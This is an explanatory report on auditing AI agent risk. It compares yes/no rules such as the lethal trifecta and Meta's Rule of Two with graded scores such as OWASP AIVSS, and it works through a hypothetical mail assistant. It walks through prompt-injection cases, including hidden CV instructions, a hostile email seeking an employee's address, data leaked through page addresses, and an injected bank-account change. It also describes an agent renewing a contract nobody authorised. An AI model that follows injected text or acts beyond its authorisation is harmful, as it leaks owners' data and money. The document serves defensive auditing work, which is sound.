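# Yes/No Checklists and Graded Measures of Capability in AI Agent Risk Audits

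## What an agent audit asks and what makes a capability partial

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose and carry out actions on other computer systems, such as sorting a mailbox, editing code or paying invoices. An agent risk audit reviews what an agent could do if it made a mistake or if somebody turned it against its owner, to help an organisation decide whether to let it run. The assessor, meaning the person, team or program that assigns the audit's answers or ratings, looks at which records the agent can read, whose text it takes in, where it can send data and what it can change.

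In the simplest audits, an assessor answers each of those questions yes or no. Many real permissions are partial, however. Web access may cover only fetching pages, or the records may have the names removed. A yes or no answer loses some of this information. The question is whether the loss ever matters, and whether graded scores or numerical estimates would do better.

### Agents, tools and permissions

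On its own, a language model only produces text. It acts through tools, which *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines as functions an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), the model receives a list of tool descriptions and writes a structured request to use one of them. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Ordinary software can therefore check each request and refuse it.

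Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Judging by downloads, tools that change something, such as by sending an email or editing a file, grew from 27% to 65% of use over that period. An agent can also gain the same access in several ways. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive with a dedicated Drive tool, a browser and the user's login, or a code-execution tool and an access token. An assessor who checks only for the Drive tool will miss the other two.

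Agents need a different kind of review from ordinary software because nobody writes down their steps in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this with invoice processing. An employee who spots something odd asks a manager, and conventional software stops when the input falls outside its rules. An agent may notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and try to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within bounds, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract.

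In this kind of audit, a capability is something an agent is permitted and equipped to do in its deployment. "Permitted" can mean what the organisation wants the agent to do or what its systems allow. An audit of possible harm has to work from what the systems allow.

AI researchers also use "capability" to mean how skilled a model is, but Stein separates the two meanings. How long an agent works without human direction depends on how its owner configures it, and how complicated a goal it can pursue depends on the underlying model and its memory. Neither depends on the agent's tools. Whether an agent can pay someone, however, depends on whether it has a payment tool, not on how skilled its model is.

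### Why permissions matter when the user is honest

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. The user need not do anything wrong. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the model directly. The attacker leaves the text where the agent will find it, on a web page or in an email, and the agent follows the instructions using its own privileges.

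The weakness arises because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. Programmers largely fixed a similar problem in databases by making the database treat a user's input as data, whatever it contains. Language models have no such separation, so David C thinks developers may never fully fix the problem.

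Email gives attackers a convenient way to reach an agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a hostile message from 2025 that reads like a routine note about a staff restructuring. It contained instructions to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The user had asked only for research on that day's emails about a new-employee process. In testing, the attack worked half the time. That figure covers only one message and one request, and OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Training can therefore make successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't limit the harm one can do.

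An agent's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do through it. David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and to ask what the worst outcome would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email."

Capability exposure is how much harm a capability makes possible, given its limits and the assets within reach. OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" for a similar idea, the harm still possible after security controls take effect. Exposure doesn't include the likelihood of harm, so two agents with identical permissions have the same exposure even if one runs on a model that is far harder for attackers to fool.

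Egress, meaning any path by which data can leave the agent's environment, is the capability that matters most for data theft. Exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party, requires data worth stealing and an egress path. When the attack uses prompt injection, it also requires a way for the attacker's text to reach the agent.

### Four kinds of limit

A partial capability is one that somebody has limited in kind, amount, destination or content without removing it.

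Web access is often limited by type of action. Every web request has a method, such as GET, which fetches a page, or POST, which typically submits something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a setting that allows only GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS. (Internet access is off unless the user turns it on.) The setting gives the agent read-only egress, or outbound access that can fetch pages but not submit forms, upload files or send messages.

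A limit on amount allows an action but restricts how much of it can happen. OpenAI gives the example of customer service, where a clerk may hand out refunds but a separate system caps how much any customer can receive, since some customers are expected to fool the clerk. For agents, the usual version is a rate limit, a maximum number of requests per minute or hour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. Under either kind of limit, the first refund or request still goes through as it would without one.

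Destination limits restrict where the agent can connect. Codex users can supply a list of approved sites or start from a ready-made list of sites where programmers download software. These lists don't reliably block an attacker's site if only the first address in a link is checked. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin on an approved site and end on the attacker's.

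The remaining kind of limit applies to content, with the organisation removing or masking parts of a record, such as names or account numbers, before the agent sees it. This reduces what the agent could send out but, unlike the other limits, does not block any route by which data could leave.

Any of these limits can lapse without anyone intending it. OpenAI warns that a software update may give a read-only connection a new write action or a new destination, so an assessor's description of a limit applies only to the version they assessed.

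### The mail assistant

A hypothetical mail assistant combines several of these limits. It handles a firm's shared mailbox for enquiries, which anyone can write to. The assistant reads each message, looks up earlier correspondence in an archive, consults the web when useful and drafts a reply, which a clerk checks and sends. It can fetch pages from any site but cannot post, and it can make only 10 requests an hour. The firm has replaced customers' names in the archive with codes, and it keeps the key that matches codes to people where the assistant cannot reach it. New enquiries contain little of value, so the archive is the asset to protect.

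The audit question of whether the assistant takes in text from strangers is easy to answer, because it does so all day. Surapani and colleagues use an inbox as their example of a resource that an agent is authorized to read and that also supplies hostile instructions.

"Can it communicate externally?" is harder to answer. One could say "no" because the assistant cannot send a message, fill in a form or upload a file, which is what most people mean by communicating. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), a web standard, similarly lists GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the requester is not asking the site to change anything. Stein also classes internet search as perception, along with other tools that read.

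The case for "yes" is that requesting a page also sends a message. The site receives the full address that the agent asked for, and OpenAI notes that websites commonly log it. A stranger could therefore send the mail assistant an enquiry with hidden instructions to copy a passage from the archive onto the end of a web address on the stranger's own site, then request that page. If the assistant followed them, the stranger could read the passage in the site's log. The clerk who approves every reply would see nothing, because the attack doesn't involve a reply. The passage could be long, since Reschke and colleagues cite a recommendation that web software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough for more than a thousand words of English.

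Both answers are accurate. In the web standard, "safe" refers to changes to the site receiving the request, while an assessor worried about theft cares about what data leaves. The gap between the two may be widening, because the QUERY method that Reschke and colleagues define counts as safe yet carries a body of content, as POST does. An administrator who allowed "safe methods only" would let QUERY through, whereas the Codex setting, which names its three methods, would block it.

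Assessors disagree in much the same way on "Does it see private data?" One can fairly answer "no" because the firm replaced customers' names with codes. A thief would learn that customer 4417 complained about a late delivery but would have no key to identify that customer. Another can answer "yes" because the firm left the rest of each message unchanged, and a customer who mentions being the only vet on a particular island can be identified without her name. The archive may also hold prices and disputes that the firm wants to keep confidential whoever the customer was, and assessors may differ on whether "private" covers those.

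### Three ways to audit, and when an audit misleads

A yes/no rule marks each capability as present or absent and bases the verdict on which ones are present. For example, it might fail any agent that can access private data, read untrusted text and communicate externally. The mail assistant's limits affect the verdict only if the assessor considers them strong enough to change a capability's "yes" to a "no".

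A graded score rates each capability on a scale of three or more levels, such as none, limited and full. It often combines the ratings into a single number, as scoring systems for software flaws do. The mail assistant's web access would get a middle rating, and the verdict would depend on where the firm set its pass mark.

A quantitative estimate measures risk in units such as probability, money, bits or time. For the mail assistant, the assessor would have to work out how much text could leave in 10 requests an hour, judge how likely a hostile email is to succeed, and compare the result with a loss the firm would accept.

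Under the yes/no rule just described, the mail assistant fails if both disputed answers are "yes" and passes otherwise. Two careful assessors with the same facts could therefore reach opposite verdicts. This looks like a weakness in the rule, but it does not yet show that the rule misleads anyone, because every audit leaves out details and many of them make no difference.

By a stricter test, an audit misleads if it leads an organisation to a worse decision than it would have made had it understood the agent's limits and the assets within reach. The audit might pass a dangerous agent or block a safe one. If the assessor writes "no" for external communication, the firm switches the assistant on, and a sensitive archive then leaks through page addresses, the audit has misled the firm. An audit with two "yes" answers also misleads if it keeps the assistant off when the archive holds nothing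 an outsider could use. But a crude answer does no damage if the firm would have rejected the assistant anyway, for example because of its cost. The firm can also restrict the assistant instead of rejecting it, so a crude "yes" may improve the decision if it prompts the firm to run the assistant without web access.

Whether an agent counts as dangerous depends on how much loss the organisation will tolerate. An audit can err by passing a dangerous agent or blocking a safe one, and the two errors seldom do equal harm. Blocking a safe agent can itself create a security risk. OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards less governed alternatives. Wrongly blocking an agent is also harder to detect, because the agent never runs and so produces none of the disclosed incidents that can reveal a wrongly passed one.

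## The case for yes/no rules

Defenders of yes/no rules start from the view that nobody can yet stop prompt injection reliably. That view still had support in mid-2026, when *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a conference talk by Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance. If attackers will sometimes take control of an agent, the safest course is never to give it a combination of capabilities that would let them do serious damage.

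### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the simplest rule of this kind. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. As a logical formula:

> data theft possible = private data AND untrusted content AND external communication

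An AND statement is true only when all its parts are true, so an agent fails if it has all three capabilities and passes if it has only two. The formula does not include how much of each capability the agent has.

Data theft by prompt injection requires all three parts. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fits the idea that removing one capability is enough to stop the attack.

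Willison counts a tool as able to communicate externally if it can make any web request, load an image or show the user a link, because each of these can carry stolen data. The mail assistant requests web pages, so it has this capability, and it also reads strangers' emails. Only its access to private data is in doubt, because the firm has replaced customers' names with codes. But Willison's cases include the theft of private source code, so an archive of confidential prices and disputes probably counts too, in which case the mail assistant fails.

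### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than theft. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent may have at most two of the properties in one session:

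> may run unsupervised = NOT (A AND B AND C)

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window, which is the text the model can read as it works. Meta also allows some changes to what an agent can do within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it picked up would still be in its context window, but the agent would have no way to send data out.

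In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of changing state as a condition, because the trifecta covers only data theft and an attacker who controls an agent can cause worse harm.

Meta's main example, a hypothetical Email-Bot, is similar to the mail assistant. The Email-Bot reads strangers' messages and the user's inbox, and sends replies. Meta would let it run if it could write only to trusted recipients, or if a person checked each draft before it was sent. The mail assistant has all three properties, because Meta's diagram of the rule counts company secrets under B and web requests under C. The clerk already checks the assistant's drafts, but nobody checks its web requests.

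### An attacker chooses the worst case

Willison calls blocking 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" in web security, and has since said the same of 99%. These percentages aren't reassuring, because attacks don't arrive at random, as hardware faults do. An attacker looks for a message that works and can keep trying.

Suppose a filter gives each hostile email an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95^20), and with 60 emails the chance is 95%. Anyone can write to the mail assistant's mailbox, so sending 60 emails is easy. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than these figures, but repeated failures also give the firm a chance to notice the attack, which is why David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls.

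An average also depends on which attacks the tester included. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Nassi (2026) tested two kinds of hidden instruction on nine production agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Plain commands worked at most 3% of the time, while commands that stayed dormant until a chosen trigger worked in 43% to 83% of trials. Averaging the two rates would misrepresent both attacks, and a tester who used only plain commands would have understated the danger by a factor of at least 14.

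Published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

Newer models resist injection better. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test Anthropic had commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where automatic checks replace most human approvals. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and suggested an attack that such checks might never catch, in which a software package's ordinary-looking test instructions make the agent download and run a malicious program. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, and a real attacker can try others. The result is still good evidence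 that attacks have become harder, and if it holds up, it weakens the claim that injection will always succeed eventually.

A yes/no rule avoids this dispute because it requires no estimate of how often an attack will work. The assessor needs to know what the agent can reach, so the verdict stays the same if the vendor replaces the model but the agent's permissions don't change.

The worst-case argument is a reason to assume that an attack succeeds, but not that limits on a capability make no difference. If an attacker takes full control of an agent that can refund at most $50 per customer, the worst case is still $50 per customer. Someone could agree with everything Willison says about 95% and still want the audit to record the size of the cap.

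### Rules that software can enforce

Yes/no rules also suit enforcement by ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the model behaving well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) uses the term "external guardrails" for controls that limit what an agent can do "whatever the model is disposed to do". *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) traces this idea to the reference monitor, a 1972 design in which every security-relevant operation has to pass a checkpoint outside the program it constrains.

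David C reports a particularly simple version from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the firm has no right to see the archive, so the mail assistant would lose access to it while handling that email. This would stop the theft, but it would also keep the assistant from looking up earlier correspondence, which is a large part of its job.

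Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, turned the Rule of Two into a program. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core software that controls what other programs may access. Mathematical proofs show that certain versions of it enforce those controls correctly. Alhindi used it to run five agents as a small firm's accounts-payable team. He labelled each tool function according to whether it returned untrusted input, returned private data, or changed or sent something. Before the agents started, a program traced where text could travel between them. Each agent passed the Rule of Two on its own, but the team as a whole failed because one agent read suppliers' emails and could pass their text, through other agents, to agents that saw private records and could approve payments or change bank details.

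The running system behaved as the check had predicted. Alhindi sent an email with an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank account, and the team of agents changed it in 7 of 40 runs. He then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only fields such as the invoice number and total, and no account changed in another 40 runs. These rates apply only to one team, one hostile email and one small model, GPT-4o mini. But the case shows that an assessor who applies the rule to one agent at a time can pass a dangerous system.

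In a separate test on a standard set of prompt injection attacks, Alhindi gave the agent only the functions each task needed. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The model made 2,095 calls to functions that the agent did not have, and the kernel refused them all. All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the agent legitimately had. About half sent money to the attacker through a payment function that the agent needed for paying bills. A list of approved payees would limit who gets the money, which a yes/no permission to pay does not, and software can enforce the list just as strictly. The enforcement argument therefore supports hard limits of any kind, including partial ones.

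Yes/no rules also help designers find repairs. If an agent fails because it has every capability on the list, removing any one of them lets it pass. Meta offers three repairs for Email-Bot: accept messages only from trusted senders, take away the private data, or restrict outgoing mail. The mail assistant exists to answer strangers, so the firm cannot filter by sender, and its replies would suffer without the archive. It uses the web only occasionally, so the firm would lose least by removing web access. Willison likewise thinks that the route by which data can leave is generally the easiest capability to remove.

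### When a partial capability counts as "no"

Neither formula settles what to do with a partial capability. An assessor has to round it to "yes" or "no", and there are two obvious ways of doing so:

- Any access counts as yes. The mail assistant then has all three properties and fails.
- Restricted access counts as no. Fetching pages then doesn't count as external communication, so the mail assistant has at most two properties and passes.

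The two rounding rules give opposite verdicts, so whoever picks between them has in effect decided the audit.

Meta's examples depend on counting restricted capabilities as absent. Its hypothetical travel assistant searches the web (A), uses a customer's private information (B) and makes bookings (C). Meta counts C as absent because a person confirms every action and because the assistant can request only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has written itself. The assistant still books trips and contacts websites. In an annotated copy of the post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner notes that Meta limits what the agent can put into a tool, whereas Willison would remove the capability.

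Meta also counts limited forms of the other two properties as a no. Its research assistant passes with limited access to private information, although the user's first request may contain some. Its coding agent passes because software filters what it reads by author, and people review text that the filter wrongly blocks. The practitioner doubted that this filter would work, since most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them. If any access counted as a yes, all three of Meta's examples would fail.

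Meta doesn't accept every restriction, though. It advises developers to concentrate on breaking the attacker's path from untrusted text through private data to an outside effect. The two assistants differ by that standard. An attacker who controls the mail assistant can make it write a customer's details into a web address, but the travel assistant's software prevents this by refusing addresses that the agent composed. A rule that counts restricted access as "no" would pass both agents, and one that counts any access as "yes" would fail both. The judgment then depends heavily on what "trusted" means, since Anthropic used a similar address rule for Claude until a researcher found a way round it, as Willison reported in July 2026.

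Willison also sometimes counts a limited capability as absent. In July 2025 he wrote that making a database connector read-only removes one leg of the trifecta, because the agent in the attack he was discussing had leaked data by writing it into a support ticket that the attacker could see. He still called the remaining risk enormous. Read-only access closed that route for the database, but read-only web access leaves the main route for leaking data open. The precautions for coding agents that Willison endorsed in August 2026 included restricting egress rather than removing it, which leaves a partial capability.

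Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, shows how to make such a rule workable. *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019 and helped inspire Meta's rule, forbids code that combines untrustworthy inputs, a programming language prone to memory errors and high privilege. It acknowledges that high privilege is "a relative term" and ranks Chromium's processes from the operating system's core down to tightly sandboxed ones. The test is still yes/no, and Chromium's security team will generally not approve new code with all three properties. To make this possible, the project has written down which languages and processes fall on which side of the line, named exceptions for particular well-tested components, and acknowledged existing code that breaks the rule. Two Chromium engineers therefore have much less room to disagree than two assessors guided only by the phrase "communicate externally".

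### What the Rule of Two leaves out

Meta presents its rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice. The rule targets the most severe results of prompt injection and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, unnecessary privileges or false information planted in its answers. Meta also expects some popular uses not to fit the rule, such as background tasks where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

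Human approval is a weak safeguard even where it is practical. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and there is evidence that most do. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command in coding sessions completed by 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. An assessor who treats "a person approves it" as equivalent to "the agent cannot do it" overestimates the protection that approval gives, although clerks who check emails may be more careful than developers who approve commands every few minutes.

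In November 2025, Willison raised a different objection, this time to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm without any private data, and that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B could make changes only where they don't affect the user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

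Ayzenberg's reply resolves the logical problem, but the assessor now has to decide which systems matter, which is a question of degree. That decision is also easy to get wrong in software. In Alhindi's version of the rule, the second property covers only private data, so an agent that read strangers' emails and made payments would pass as long as it accessed no private records. It would fail under Ayzenberg's reading, which counts the payment system as sensitive.

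## The case for graded scores

A firm that applied the Rule of Two to all its agents would have one list of agents that pass and another of agents that fail, with neither list ranked. If 30 agents fail and the security team has time to examine five this month, the team needs another way to choose the five. Supporters of graded scores argue that agents with the same yes/no answers can differ greatly in capability exposure, and that a good audit should show which ones could do the most harm.

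Suppose the firm that runs the mail assistant also has a payments agent that reads suppliers' emails, sees their unredacted bank details, can post to any website and pays invoices without anyone checking. If any access counts as "yes", both agents have all three of Meta's properties. But an attacker who controls the mail assistant gets pieces of an archive with the customers' names removed, while one who controls the payments agent can empty the firm's account. An assessor who graded each property as none, limited or full could record this difference. The payments agent would get "full" three times, and the mail assistant only once, for reading strangers' text.

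Two uses of the same permission can also carry different risks. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents operate, has a yes/no table of which roles may use which tools. It then raises a request's risk level by one step if the request affects more than 10 records, and by another if nobody can undo the result. Deleting 500 records may require the same permission as deleting one, but it gets a higher risk level.

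### Deciding what to review first

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue that graded scores help organisations set priorities. Their framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, is based on the view that organisations cannot keep doing an in-depth, customised assessment of every agent, so riskier agents should get more scrutiny and low-risk ones "a lighter touch". For each agent, a team lists the risks that come with its design and capabilities, rates the impact and likelihood of each from 1 to 5, and deals with those that reach the organisation's threshold.

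In Khoo and colleagues' two hypothetical examples, the number of applicable risks falls from 38 to 10 for a research agent that searches the web, and from 48 to 25 for a coding agent that builds simple web apps. One of the coding agent's ratings shows what a yes/no answer would leave out. The agent can delete database tables, but it works only in a staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it, so Khoo and colleagues rate the impact 3 out of 5. A checklist would record "can delete data: yes" whether the tables held test data or the firm's only customer records.

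The length of these shortlists also depends on the thresholds. The research agent's company addresses a risk only if its likelihood is at least 4, while the coding agent's company, which is more cautious, starts at 3, so some of the gap between 10 and 25 risks reflects the companies rather than the agents. A threshold also turns the grades back into yes/no answers, but the team can still use the grades to see which risks are far above the threshold, and can lower the threshold when it has more time.

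*STARS* (2026) applies the same idea while an agent is running. It scores the risk of each use of a skill (an add-on that teaches an agent to do a particular task) from 0 to 1, so reviewers with limited time can start with the highest-scoring uses.

To set priorities, such as picking five agents out of 30, a security team only needs scores that put the agents in roughly the right order. A score of 8 doesn't have to mean twice as much danger as a score of 4.

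### How AIVSS works

OWASP publishes a more elaborate system, AIVSS, for scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents. The latest version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS scores each vulnerability separately, in the agent where it occurs, so an agent with several vulnerabilities gets several scores.

The calculation begins with the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage follows, both to the system that contains it and to connected systems. OWASP then adds points for the agent because it reasons that the same flaw does more harm there. It gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker into a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool,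 but an agent could also read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

Research on agent skills supports supplementing CVSS. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports CVSS scores of only 1.84 for data exposure and 2.30 for supply-chain risks, yet judges both suspicious. The danger comes from what the skills could lead an agent to do, such as sending data out, and CVSS doesn't measure that. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) separately rates skills that become more dangerous in combination, for example when one reads data and another can send it out.

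In AIVSS, the assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives plausible ratings for the mail assistant. Its vulnerability is that a stranger's email can make it request a web address containing text from the archive.

| Factor | Rated 0 if | Rated 1 if | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | a person approves every action | the agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
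| Tools | its tools are read-only, or it has no external access | it has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | it takes only structured inputs | plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | it ignores its surroundings | many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | the same input gives the same result | results vary widely and safeguards are weak | 1 |
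| Opacity | logs fully explain its actions | nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | it has no memory | its memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | it uses one fixed account | it can switch roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | it works alone | it belongs to a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | its setup is fixed | it can change its own tools or run code it writes | 0 |

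The ratings add up to 5, but several are debatable. Autonomy gets a 1 because nobody approves the assistant's web requests, but an assessor focused on the clerk's check on replies might choose 0. Persistence gets a 1 only if the archive counts as memory.

Two formulas turn the ratings into a score:

> uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> final score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

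The first bracket, 10 minus the CVSS base score, is the maximum uplift, and the factor sum determines how much of it applies. The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language, which makes a published demonstration easy to reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

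Suppose the mail assistant's flaw has a CVSS base score of 7.0. That is 3.0 points below the maximum of 10, so the uplift is 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455. With no mitigation, the final score is 8.455, which the assessor reports as 8.5. In AIVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical, so this flaw is High.

The size of the uplift can help show what to repair. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the uplift raises it to 7.1. For cases like this, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for instance by giving it less autonomy or a shorter memory, because fixing the flaw would barely reduce the score.

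### What moves the score

If the firm gave the mail assistant broad, powerful tools, such as control over the firm's cloud servers, the Tools rating would rise from 0 to 1, but the final score would rise only from 8.5 to 8.7. Both scores are High, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent when they set priorities. The new tools would therefore not change the flaw's priority.

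An assessor should also raise the CVSS base score, because an attacker could now do more damage. If the base score rose to 9.0, the final score would be 9.6, which is Critical. AIVSS can therefore reflect a large change in permissions, but mostly through the CVSS score and hardly at all through the factor for tools.

The Tools factor has so little effect because all ten factors have equal weight. Improving the logs enough to move Opacity from 1 to 0 would lower the score as much as taking away every powerful tool. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each kind of risk (for tool misuse they are autonomy, tools and language), but the formula doesn't use the list. *AgentStripes* (2026), another graded scheme, partly avoids this trade-off by capping the final grade of an agent that falls short on any of several key safeguards.

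Relabelling the mail assistant's mitigation as "partial" multiplies its score of 8.455 by a mitigation factor of 0.83, which cuts it to 7.0. This change is almost five times as large as the effect of moving Tools from 0 to 1. It cancels nearly the whole uplift, so the score ends up about where it would be if the firm had rated all ten factors 0.

The "partial" label is also easy to claim. OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate safeguards that work, yet its definition of "partial" includes safeguards that are incomplete or untested under realistic attack. The firm might claim the label because the clerk checks replies, though not web requests. A score of 7.0 is still High, so the label wouldn't change the band here, but it would matter to a firm that set its own cut-off at 8.

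A "Strong" mitigation rating has an even bigger effect because it multiplies the score by 0.67. The score cannot exceed 10 before mitigation, so it cannot exceed 6.7 afterward. A flaw with this rating can therefore never rank above Medium, whatever the agent can do.

For partial capabilities, the most serious problem with AIVSS is its definition of the Tools factor. The factor has three levels, and the lowest, 0.0, is for an agent with "read-only tools or no external access". The mail assistant can leak the archive through page addresses, but it gets the same 0.0 as an assistant with no network connection. The middle level is only for agents with a mixture of reading and writing tools. A lenient assessor can make the same mistake with a yes/no checklist by treating read-only egress as no egress.

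*Recursive Governance* (2026) has a ten-point scale for the harm an agent could do, and it also puts read-only retrieval on the lowest step. Extra steps are useful only if the designers put the boundaries where the possible harm changes. A careful AIVSS assessor could still distinguish the two assistants by giving the disconnected one a lower CVSS score for loss of confidentiality. But they would already need to know that fetching a page can leak data, since the rubric doesn't indicate this.

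None of the ten factors covers the assistant's other limits either, so the cap of 10 requests an hour and the removal of customers' names can affect the result only through the CVSS score or the mitigation label.

### How far to trust the numbers

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings but don't measure the distances between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may represent a very different increase in harm from the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, because the result would be meaningless. This rules out, for example, reporting that a security team's average score fell from 8.1 to 7.6 over a year.

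The same objection applies to the formula. Dividing the factor sum by ten averages ten ratings, each on an ordinal scale of none, partial and full. The calculation treats partial autonomy as exactly half of full autonomy, and as equal to partial opacity. Neither assumption has an obvious basis, so the decimals in the final score suggest more precision than the ratings support.

OWASP also describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional. The framework's designers agreed on this one-third discount for strong mitigation because they believe no safeguard can remove all the risk an agent adds. It is an informed guess, which they plan to adjust once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

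The formula has already changed once, and the change can substantially alter a flaw's score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used an older version, 0.5, to assess a protocol for payments by AI agents. That version averaged the CVSS score with the agent score, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored 6.3, or Medium. Under version 0.8, the uplift can only add to the CVSS score, so the same flaw would score at least 8.9 before any discount for mitigation. A firm that compared its scores across the two versions could mistake the change in formula for an increase in risk.

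AIVSS may also help less with setting priorities than its range of 0 to 10 suggests. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. After the uplift, the scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. A security team that sorted these only by band would have two groups, the same number a yes/no rule provides. The examples all illustrate serious risks and assume no mitigation, so an ordinary set of findings would probably spread out more.

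### Tracking changes in an agent's permissions

Grades could also show how an agent changes over time. If the firm raised the mail assistant's limit from 10 requests an hour to 1,000, or let it read a second archive, the answers on its yes/no checklist would stay the same, but its scores in a sufficiently detailed graded audit would change.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, built a tool for this purpose. The name refers to a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program. Their version lists what an agent is allowed to do, including its tools, permissions, memory and the actions that need approval. A program then calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs:

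- how much the agent does without a person
- the risk level of its most dangerous tool
- the sensitivity of its data
- its exposure to outside systems
- how long its memory lasts
- weaknesses in governance, such as missing logs or approvals

Two of these inputs, data sensitivity and external exposure, correspond closely to questions in the yes/no rules. AIVSS has no separate factor for either.

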